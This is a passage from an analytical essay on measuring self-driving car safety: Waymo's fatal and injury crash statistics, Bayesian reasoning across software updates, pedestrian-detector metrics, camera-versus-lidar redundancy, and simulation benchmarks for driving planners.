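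If we count only the crashes that Waymo caused, we must also remove blameless drivers from the human total, such as those hit while stopped at a red light. Waymo's defenders could argue that other people caused both of its crashes. If so, and if removing the blameless drivers halved the human rate, Waymo would have had no crashes where three were expected. The probability of that is 5%. This result is slightly better for Waymo, but it depends on an assumed share of blame and on a measure picked after seeing the data.

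If the count is two and stays at two, Waymo will pass the 5% standard at about 286 million miles, a few weeks after June. Anyone who repeats the test every month until Waymo passes will be wrong more than 5% of the time, so passing wouldn't prove much by itself.

### When the software changes

All of this treats the 271.3 million miles as the record of one driver. Liu and Koopman doubt that it is, because the software has changed many times. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the latest quarter added about 50 million. If a new release restarted the count at the beginning of that quarter, human drivers would again be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over the miles counted. A single release would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take about eight months at the current pace, to show that it was no worse than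 human drivers.

Waymo gives several reasons for pooling miles from different releases. Splitting the miles into smaller groups makes every comparison weaker. More than half of the miles are recent, driven after September 2025. Researchers also routinely pool different products. IIHS, for example, has combined several manufacturers' automatic braking systems to estimate the technology's overall effect.

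That precedent supports an estimate of Waymo's average effect on safety, which is what Waymo says the figures are for. But a passenger's safety depends on the current release, and the average can look good even if one release is dangerous. Suppose an update doubled the rate of fatal crashes and ran for 5 million miles before Waymo withdrew it. Even if the earlier rate were as high as that of human drivers, the update would add only about 0.1 expected fatal crashes, too few to notice in the total. Waymo acknowledges that the safety of a new release is a separate question and answers it by testing the software before releasing it.

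Restarting the count of miles at zero after every update seems too strict, though. Most updates leave much of the system unchanged, and a long safe record is some reason to expect the next version to be safe. It is hard to decide how much of the old evidence to keep.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed one answer, conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Few people can honestly state so much in advance. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the car.

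Say that an assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than a demanding target ε, and wants to know whether it is below the human rate p. If the car then drives n miles without a death, the least favourable assumption is that a good car only just meets the target and a bad car is only just worse than human drivers. The assessor's confidence that the car beats the human rate is then at least

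θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

In this example, p is the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the target ε is one-tenth of that rate. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence that the car meets the target needs about 300 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it beats the benchmark. An assessor who starts at 90% needs 76 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. The classical figure of 275 million miles is close to what the assessor who starts at 50% needs.

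Once there have been deaths, the assessor also has to state a lowest believable rate, because one death rules out a perfect car. In an example using Waymo's fatal crashes, the target is 80% below the human rate and the lowest believable rate is 90% below it. Among cars that meet the target, the safest now fits the evidence worst, because two fatal crashes would be surprisingly many for it. That car would have exactly two in 271.3 million miles about 9.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a car at the human rate, so the evidence favours the safer car by 2.2 to 1. An assessor who began 50% confident that the car meets the target ends at least 69% confident, and one who began at 90% ends at 95%. After a third crash, the evidence would instead favour the car at the human rate by 4.5 to 1. The results of such a cautious method are therefore very sensitive to the lowest rate the assessor will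 believe.

The same approach can carry evidence across an update. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target, and 95% confident that the update made nothing worse, the two doubts add up to at most 10%. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the new version meets the target before it has driven a mile. In the example without deaths, the new version then has to drive 76 million miles instead of 300 million.

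Koopman could accept every step of this calculation and still reject the second 95%. That figure has to come from simulation, road tests and engineers' knowledge of what they changed. If a flawed update led to the school-bus recall, as Cummings suggested, the recall is a reason to be careful with the figure. The method narrows the dispute over updates to whether the second 95% is justified, but doesn't resolve it.

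### When miles differ

Every calculation so far also assumes that each mile carries the same independent risk. Learned components fit that assumption poorly, because their performance depends on conditions such as rain and darkness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose splitting the operating domain into situations and keeping a separate risk estimate for each. Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. Their method divides each new piece of evidence among the situations it may have come from, according to how likely each one is. It then weights the eight estimates by how often each situation occurs.

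They tried the method on an object detector trained on a public set of driving images and reported the results for detecting people. The separate estimates showed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. But they tested only one component and left combining several to future work, so the method can't yet replace a crash rate for the whole car.

Waymo says that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles contain almost no evidence about driving in snow, however small the overall uncertainty becomes.

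Failures may also not be independent of each other. In early April 2026, according to Understanding AI, cars from the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers rarely all fail at once. If a fleet can, a long record without serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies, because the main danger may be a mass failure that hasn't happened yet.

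### Injuries as a substitute for deaths

Because deaths are so rare, it takes far fewer miles to show an improvement in safety by counting injuries instead. Human drivers in Teoh's data had about 68 crashes with a nonfatal injury for each fatal one. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024, and that difference is much too large to be explained by chance.

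A fleet's rate of fatal crashes is its rate of injury crashes multiplied by the share of those crashes that kill someone. Injury data measure only the first of these. They predict deaths well if the share is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers, which is likely when the cars have the same kinds of crash at similar speeds, but fewer of them. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so each of its injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill someone for its rate of fatal crashes to match theirs.

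Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Many of these collisions happen at low speed, which suggests that Waymo's injury crashes should be less deadly than average.

The few deaths so far are weak evidence in the other direction. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 82%, Waymo would be expected to have had about 1.1, and two or more would happen by chance about 30% of the time, which is no cause for concern. The share of serious crashes that were fatal is more unusual. Among human drivers, about one in ten of the crashes that Waymo classes as "serious injury or worse" is fatal (6 of the expected 58). At least two of Waymo's three such crashes appear to have been fatal, which would happen about 3% of the time if the human proportion applied.

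Three crashes are far too few to rely on, but deaths could plausibly fall by less than serious injuries. A careful robotaxi avoids most of the crashes it would otherwise cause and many others that it could prevent, but it can do little about a speeding car that hits it from behind at a red light. Crashes of that kind may make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of serious-injury crashes. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries should therefore not be quoted as a 95% reduction in deaths.

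Minor injuries might not predict serious ones at all when a car fails in a new way. In 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Few human drivers would have done that, and no count of earlier minor injuries would have predicted it.

Some failures may also go uncounted. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, but they could easily have died. Waymo's comparison would have left out their deaths because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo.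 The human data follow the same rule, which is fair as long as robotaxis and human drivers stop in lanes of moving traffic about equally often.

Suppose that Waymo's software had a fault that killed someone once every 100 million miles and rarely caused lesser injuries. Waymo's cars have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, so the fault would raise that number to 68, and nobody would notice. If fatal crashes had otherwise fallen by the same proportion as injury crashes, to about 0.4 per 100 million miles, the fault would more than triple the fatal crash rate.

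Only miles driven without such a death can rule out the fault. If none of Waymo's fatal crashes up to June 2026 came from an error by its own cars, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal errors per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. That limit is about half the rate at which human drivers are in fatal crashes for any reason. Using only the miles from the latest quarter, the limit is about 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

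## Tests of learned perception

A fault that killed someone once every 100 million miles could go unnoticed in crash records for years. Engineers can look for such faults much sooner by running a car's perception software on recorded images and counting the objects it misses. These tests are cheap and reveal thousands of errors, but it is harder to tell how the errors would affect a car on the road.

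### How testers score a detector

Testers start with images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, car and cyclist. The detector draws its own boxes on the same images and gives each one a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a human-drawn box enough, where overlap means the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector draws a pedestrian's box at the right size but half a width too far to the left, the overlap is one-third. A test that requires an overlap of 0.3 counts this as a detection, but one that requires 0.5 counts it as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

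*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) reports results for a small pedestrian detector called YOLOv8n. In one set of 200 street images with 1,892 marked pedestrians, the detector drew 158 boxes, of which 100 were correct. Its precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, was 63%, and its recall, the share of marked pedestrians that it found, was 5%. The recall is probably so low because Hüger used the smallest version of the model and shrank the images to 640 pixels, which leaves few pixels for a distant pedestrian.

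Both scores depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers usually combine them into one number, average precision. Suppose some images contain four pedestrians and the detector draws four boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct, and the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. Testers lower the threshold one box at a time and note the precision each time the detector finds another pedestrian. It is 1 at the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The missed pedestrian counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision, which is the average of this number over pedestrians, cars and other classes. But a car uses only one threshold for each class, so the score includes thresholds that the car will never use.

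### From frames to encounters

A car whose perception system has a recall of 90% could overlook far fewer or far more than one pedestrian in ten, because it has many chances to detect each pedestrian.

Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of frames. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, a half-second delay was enough to cause a collision, so we can call an encounter a failure if the detector misses the pedestrian in all of the first five frames. Suppose also that someone steps out like this once every 1,000 miles.

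| How the misses are related | Chance of missing five frames in a row | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million |
| The detector never finds 1% of pedestrians, and its other misses are independent | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| After one miss, it has an 80% chance of missing the next frame too | 1 in 24 | 24,000 |

Recall per frame is 90% in every row, but the failure rate differs by a factor of about 4,000. Real detectors are unlikely to be near the top row because successive frames are almost identical. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat against a dark wall in one frame, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later.

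Tracking helps with some of these misses. Once the software has found a pedestrian, it can estimate her position if the detector loses her for a few frames. Longer gaps are harder, and *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) addresses them. But a tracker can't help with a pedestrian the detector hasn't found yet, which is the case in the table.

Most misses have no effect on the driving. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) asks whether a sensor has failed if it misses an object in one frame out of 60, or doesn't detect one a mile away. At 60 frames per second, a car going 25 mph travels about 19 centimetres between frames, so missing an object in one frame is harmless. Recall gives the same weight to missing a person sitting outside a café as to missing a child about to cross the road.

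Measuring recall can also miss a real danger. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Even if the perception software detects the vehicle in every frame, it may get its speed wrong by repeatedly putting it in slightly the wrong place, and the car may turn when it shouldn't. The paper proposes listing the patterns of errors that would make a manoeuvre dangerous, then using the errors in single frames to calculate a limit on the chance of each pattern. This calculation can change with the driving conditions.

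### Fog, darkness and distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes covariate shift, a common kind of distribution shift in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. A blurred camera or heavier fog than the designers expected can have the same effect.

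In the trial of their method, Herd and colleagues tested YOLOv12, a larger detector than Hüger's, on about 10,000 American driving images. It found 16,101 of the 24,650 people, or 65.3%. It found 65.0% of the 4,242 people in clear daylight, 58% of the 375 on rainy nights, and only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

The result for fog is alarming but imprecise. The 95% range for recall would run from about 8% to 45% even if the 22 people were independent tests, which people in the same foggy image are not. The poor result in fog also barely affects the overall score, because finding all 22 people would have raised the detector's total recall only from 65.3% to 65.4%.

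In daylight and good weather, the detector still missed a third of the labelled people, so weather can't explain most of its misses. Distance and size seem to matter more. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 objects from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Both detectors missed 5% of objects within 10 metres and 58% of those more than 50 metres away. Both missed 46% of bicycles but only 23% of cars.

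Test sets often contain too few difficult images to measure how well a system handles them. Hüger started with 1,000 frames from a public European collection. His software classed two of them as night scenes and three as having glare. He then compared 200 frames chosen at random with 200 chosen because they seemed risky, for example because a pedestrian was small or close to a vehicle. Testing revealed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition in 34% of the random frames and 98.5% of the frames chosen for risk.

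That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a frame could only count if it belonged to one of his risk categories, and about 63% of the 1,000 frames belonged to none. A random sample could therefore be expected to score at most 37%, and it scored 34%. The method is good at finding risky frames, but this detector missed someone in nearly all risky frames, including those in the random sample. The method also couldn't find night scenes, because the data contained none. Hüger recommends that testers report the score for each condition and say when they had too few images to judge it.

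Bad weather has a similar gap. According to *SAMFusion* (2025), researchers typically test methods that combine sensors only on recordings made in favourable weather.

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A car could cope with many perception errors by slowing down if it could detect when its perception was unreliable. One way is to use the detector's confidence scores. A detector is well calibrated if those scores match its accuracy, so that about 900 of every 1,000 detections with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers have often found neural networks to be overconfident, particularly on images unlike their training data.

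A detector can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 1,000 detections, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 855 of the clear-weather detections (95%) and 45 of those in fog (45%) are correct, then 900 of the 1,000 are correct overall. That matches the 90% confidence, even though most of the detections in fog are wrong.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes that the car combine the model's uncertainty with measurements of fog, rain and light. In its example of a self-parking car, engineers work out which conditions could make the car miss a pedestrian, and a statistical model uses the current conditions to estimate how likely the detector is to work. This seems sensible, but the estimate for fog can only be as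 good as the evidence on how the detector performs in fog, and that evidence covers only 22 people.

Confidence scores also leave out the most dangerous errors. When a detector misses a pedestrian completely, it draws no box, so there is no score to check.

So engineers also build monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, a task usually called out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to explain why this is difficult. A car designed for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain. It might also meet a European sign that was rare in its training images, or one that was in the images but that the model failed to learn. In the last two cases the car is where its designers intended, so checking its location and the weather won't reveal the problem.

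False alarms are a serious obstacle. If a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about 1 alarm in 530 is real. At 10 frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, and it can't brake for all of them. Engineers could make the car wait for several flagged frames in a row before braking, but false alarms, like misses, persist from frame to frame, so waiting helps less than it would if errors in different frames were independent.

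### Altered signs and objects

Some unfamiliar inputs are designed to fool a model. Researchers have made stickers that cause a model to misread a stop sign, and printed patterns that hide a person or an object from a detector. These attacks often succeed most of the time on research models. Many attacks that fool a research model fail on production cars, although some work reliably on particular cars.

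Several factors probably explain the difference. An attacker can inspect a research model and adjust the sticker until it works, but carmakers keep their models secret. The sticker also has to keep working as the car approaches and the angle and light change. A commercial system may check a sign against a map or remember one it has already recognised. Remembering signs can also help the attacker, since a car that briefly accepts a fake sign may go on obeying it.

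The success rate of attacks on a research model is a poor estimate of how easily someone could fool a car in traffic. But the experiments do show that a network can rely on features of a sign that people ignore. That matters even if nobody attacks the car, because dirt, graffiti or a shadow might occasionally cause a similar error.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla defends using only cameras partly on the grounds that people drive by sight. Miller recounts that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, told an audience in 2019 that they had driven there without using lasers to see. He added that roads are built for vision, since signs and traffic lights are meant to be seen. He called lidar a "crutch" that gives a false sense of progress.

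Ashok Elluswamy (2026) made the same argument in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He added that engineers turned to extra sensors around 2008 because software couldn't extract enough information from camera images, and that they no longer need those sensors.

Cost is also part of the argument. Miller says the sensors and computers on a Waymo car may have cost more than $100,000 in 2019, compared with about $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. A company can put more cars on the road if each one costs less, and a larger fleet collects more examples of rare events. Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, from which the company selects the unusual parts.

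Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that extra sensors make a car less safe. In August 2025, Futurism quoted him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said such disagreements were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo was already testing its cars on highways at the time, with an employee behind the wheel, and Waymo (2026) describes a growing network of freeways where its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

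Waymo accepts some of Tesla's case. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports a talk by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, who agreed that people drive using only their eyes. He called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or a car that roughly matches human drivers. But for a company that wants to do much better than people, he said, weak sensors lead to a "safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each further tenfold reduction in failures takes about ten times as much work, so rapid early progress is weak evidence of where a design will stop improving.

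Dolgov's examples came from Waymo's own recordings. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing, while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Lidar also detected children chasing dogs across an unlit street. Another Waymo got a tree branch stuck on it that its wipers couldn't remove, and drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors. Dolgov said each of the company's six generations of hardware had been much cheaper than the last. Jain says a Waymo car has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and Waymo says the sixth generation uses less than half as many cameras as the fifth.

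The comparison with human drivers is weaker than Tesla makes it sound. People drive using eyes and a human brain, but that doesn't prove that eight cameras and a present-day network can drive as well, let alone much better. Elluswamy and Dolgov could both be right, since a camera-only car might match an average driver and still fall short of Waymo's target.

Waymo's driving record also can't show how its cars would have performed without lidar and radar, because all of them carry both. Waymo nevertheless says that after more than 200 million miles "the data is clear" that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, software and operating domain, and any of these could account for some of its safety record. Dolgov's recordings are important evidence that lidar sometimes detects what a camera can't, but they don't show how often this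 prevents a crash.

A camera-only car could stay safe in a dust storm if it noticed how little it could see and slowed down or stopped. Miller notes that human drivers slow down in glare. US regulators have been investigating since 2024 whether Tesla's driver-assistance system notices when glare, fog or dust limits what its cameras can see. Detecting unfamiliar or degraded inputs is more important for Tesla than for Waymo, because a Tesla has no other kind of sensor to reveal that its cameras have missed something.

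Controlled comparisons exist only for research models. On nuScenes, Cao and colleagues' camera detector had a mean average precision of 55.0% and their lidar detector 65.5%. Four detectors that combined the two sensors scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. This favours Waymo's side, but adding cameras to lidar helped much less than adding lidar to cameras. Cameras did better on some objects. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, and the lidar detector alone found 14.3%.

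Musk's worry about conflicting sensors has some experimental support. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to each of two published detectors that used lidar and radar, then tested them on cars recorded in clear weather, rain, fog and snow. The camera improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little and sometimes made detection worse. When the researchers trained the system to ignore the parts of each image that snow or rain had spoiled, accuracy rose to as much as 7.4 percentage points above that of lidar and radar alone. In this experiment, then, the camera caused the problem, and the researchers solved it without removing the camera.

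The nearest thing to a test on real Teslas came in 2021, when the company stopped using radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* describes a Washington Post investigation in which nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts reported more crashes and near misses after the change. Their accounts are a reason for concern, but they are recollections rather than crash rates, and later software may have fixed any problem.

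### What a second sensor is worth

The strongest argument for several sensors is that they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels will miss the same object only once in 100 million, which is far less often than any single detector misses one.

The calculation changes completely if a few misses share a cause. Let p be the chance that each channel misses an object, and let f be the fraction of misses that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both miss is then

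fp + ((1 − f)p)²

With p at 1 in 10,000 and f at 1%, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 100 million. The two channels therefore both miss about one object in a million, a hundred times as many as before. Shared causes account for nearly all of these misses, so eliminating the rest would hardly help. Engineers call this common-cause failure, which is why they care more about f than about adding a third or fourth sensor with the same weakness.

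In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the driver-assistance company Mobileye argued that cameras and lidar should rarely make the same error at the same time. It accepted that fog, rain and snow affect both sensors but argued that they cause different errors. In bad weather, a camera might miss a real object while lidar detects a false one in reflections from particles in the air. If the car reacts whenever either sensor reports an object, missed detections lead to a collision only when both sensors miss the same object. However, the car also reacts to false detections from either sensor.

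More recent results count against the assumption that different sensors fail independently. Park and colleagues found that in severe weather lidar and radar often return only a few points from an object, so they can miss objects in the same weather that blinds the camera. Within 10 metres, Cao and colleagues' camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and their lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed.

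That corresponds to an f of about 20% in the formula above. With the same f, two channels that each miss 1 object in 10,000 would together miss 1 in 50,000. This is not an estimate for a real car, because its detectors would have to be more than a thousand times better than these, and their remaining misses might have quite different causes. Some of the shared misses may also be objects hidden from both sensors by other objects. Those misses still matter, because adding sensors to the same roof would not reveal a pedestrian behind a van.

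Shared causes of failure can also lie in the software. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that engineers can't assume neural networks are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data, though its results don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to faults that corrupt data before the software combines it, such as a frozen frame or a delay. Two detectors could also learn the same mistakes if the same people labeled their training data.

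How a car combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* distinguishes a system that merges all its sensors into one account of the road from a system with separate channels, each of which could drive the car safely alone. Only the second can benefit from independence. Waymo's design seems closer to the first. Dolgov said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because the software combines their data into a single view. But when Waymo announced its new hardware, it said that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Both statements can be true of the sensors, but one faulty model could still discard good data from any of them, as happened when Cruise's software rejected the correct lidar position before its car hit a bus.

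### From research detectors to real cars

Neither Waymo nor Tesla lets outsiders test its complete perception system, so most published results come from models that no company uses. Herd and colleagues' detector, for example, worked with images of about one megapixel, while Waymo's new cameras have 17 megapixels. It also judged each image on its own, without tracking, lidar or a map. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which wouldn't be plausible if its cars overlooked a third of the pedestrians who mattered.

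Miss rates from research models shouldn't be applied to a deployed car. Results from these models are better used to test the assumptions behind a safety argument. Cao and colleagues found a counterexample to the assumption that cameras and lidar miss objects independently, so a company that relies on this assumption needs its own data to show that its system is different. A company that bases a safety claim on average recall also needs such data, because a detector with a respectable average found only 5 of 22 people in fog.

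Tests like these are harder to apply to Tesla's end-to-end network, which doesn't have to list objects. Elluswamy says engineers can attach probes to the network to see how it represents the surroundings. But the network could fail to brake for a pedestrian even when a probe shows that it has detected her, so the probe's recall would be weak evidence of how well the car drives.

Waymo could answer some of these questions with recordings it already has. It could run camera-only and lidar-only detectors on them, as Cao and colleagues did on public data, and publish how often both miss the same pedestrian at each distance and in each kind of weather. This would be harder for Tesla because its customers' cars have only cameras. It needs another way to find out what the cameras missed, such as a driver who intervenes or a test car fitted with lidar.

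## Simulation and track tests of driving decisions

A car can detect every vehicle at a junction and still pull out in front of one. Perception tests can't reveal that mistake, so engineers also test the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, on simulated streets. They can repeat a dangerous conflict thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reports tens of billions of miles in simulation, compared with 200 million driverless miles on real roads. Simulated miles are useful only if the simulated road users behave like real ones and the car would drive the same way on a real street.

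### Replayed and reactive traffic

In the simplest test, testers give the planner a few seconds of a recorded human drive, have it plan a path, and measure how far that path is from the one the human took. Researchers call this open-loop testing because the planner doesn't control the car, so its choices never affect the input it receives next. A planner gets a worse score for passing a parked van on a different but equally safe line. It can also score well without any data about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a simple network matched the best results using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

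In log replay, testers simulate the car following the planner's path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose the human driver had slowed down to let a van merge. If the planner keeps its speed, the recorded van merges anyway and hits the car, although a real van driver might have waited. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found many such collisions once a car departed from the recording. Replay can also hide a danger. If the planner cuts in just ahead of another car, the recorded car carries on smoothly, while a real driver might brake hard or swerve.

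In closed-loop simulation, the planner keeps choosing new paths as it drives, and the other road users react to it. nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded city driving, also uses "closed-loop" for tests in which the other vehicles don't react. *CarPLAN* (2026) explains that nuPlan's "non-reactive" vehicles follow the recording, while its "reactive" ones follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration mainly from its speed and the gap ahead.

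Wang and colleagues, who work for the car-parts maker Bosch, collected published results for eight planners on two tests. NAVSIM asks for a single four-second path and replays the traffic. It scores the path as

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault and DAC for staying on the road, so a serious failure on either reduces the score to zero. The rest is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. The other test, Bench2Drive, makes the planner drive 220 short routes in an artificial city. Its driving score is the share of each route completed, with deductions for infractions. These are five of the eight planners:

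| Planner | Replay score (NAVSIM) | Driving score (Bench2Drive) | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

The two tests ranked the eight planners in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Eight planners is a small sample, and a single planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Still, replay seems to be a decent guide to which planner is better, but it is a poor guide to how well any of them drives. No one could tell from UniAD's score of 83 that it would fail five routes out of six.

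SafeDrive scored best of all eight on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it came fifth on the routes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. But they say that the scoring rules behind these figures report slow driving separately, so caution may not be the whole explanation. Caution can also distort a safety score. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), a planner called PlanTF rarely hit anything in unfamiliar scenes because it barely moved.

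Distance from the human's path is a much worse guide to how well a planner drives than the replay score. Among seven planners, Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between that distance and the driving score. UniAD stayed closest to the human's path but had the second-worst driving score. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found almost no correlation between such distance measures and closed-loop scores on nuPlan.

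Open-loop tests only put a planner in situations that a competent human got into, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). In a closed-loop test, the planner has to deal with the results of its own choices. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second is half a metre out after five seconds, and has caused its own distribution shift by moving to a position that few human recordings contain.

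It is less clear how much of the gap comes from reactive traffic. Wang and colleagues describe Bench2Drive's traffic as reactive, but Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, class it as non-reactive. In ordinary scenes, reactive traffic can make very little difference. In one comparison, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions in 2.96% of six-second runs with replayed traffic and 2.89% with reactive traffic. *Dash2Sim* also found little difference over 15 seconds. Presumably few other drivers in such short scenes have reason to react.

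The difference is larger where drivers have to negotiate. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) lists results for a learned planner called Diffusion Planner, which scored 89.9 with replayed traffic and 82.4 with reactive traffic on the same nuPlan scenes. On InterPlan, which concentrates on interactions between vehicles, it scored 24.7. InterPlan's scenes are also harder in other ways, so the other vehicles' reactions can't explain the whole drop. But a company that tested its planner only on replayed everyday driving would have had little warning of such a low score.

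### How simulated drivers should behave

A planner's score in simulation can depend on how the other vehicles react to it. Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's formula-driven vehicles with ones trained on recordings of human drivers, and the scores changed a great deal. For example, the human driver's own recorded drive, scored as if a planner had produced it, got 75.9 out of 100 among the formula-driven vehicles and 94.3 among the trained ones. The formula accounts only for the vehicle ahead, so its vehicles tend to push through junctions where a person would give way.

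The new traffic also reversed some rankings. In the hardest scenes of the original test, PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules, beat the learned planner PlanTF by 75.2 to 60.3. When machine learning controlled the surrounding vehicles, PlanTF won by 73.4 to 67.3. PDM-Closed itself uses the Intelligent Driver Model, so the vehicles around it in the original test followed much the same rule as it did.

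Learned traffic may be biased the other way, in favour of planners that also learned from human recordings. Peng and colleagues let only the vehicles that interact most with the car react to it. The rest follow the recording, which probably helps any planner that drives like the recorded human. Testers also cannot simply choose the most lifelike traffic, because *ReactSim-Bench* found that traffic models that matched recorded driving more closely sometimes reacted worse when the car did something new. A company that reports a closed-loop score therefore also needs to say whose driving the other cars imitated.

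### Waymo's reference driver

A benchmark can rank planners but can't show which score is good enough. Waymo puts its software and a simulated human driver in the same conflicts and requires the software to do at least as well. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), all of whom worked for Waymo, describe the method in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. They call the simulated driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk or tired and never looks away, which makes it better than any real driver, since everyone looks away sometimes.

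To select conflicts for testing, engineers first list combinations of road user, position, manoeuvre and road layout, and discard those that can't lead to a collision. They compare the rest with police records and with recordings of crashes and near misses, and add events from Waymo's own test drives. Each conflict starts with a surprising action by someone else, such as a person jumping from the back of a delivery truck. Waymo's staff act out many of these on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be in danger. The simulator reuses the sensor data, and engineers can alter the recorded speeds and positions to make a collision harder to avoid. They avoid adding many conflicts in which the reference driver always or never avoids a collision, because those don't help distinguish good driving from bad.

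The reference driver then needs a response time. Waymo's researchers fitted one to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and found that it depends on how quickly the surprise develops:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

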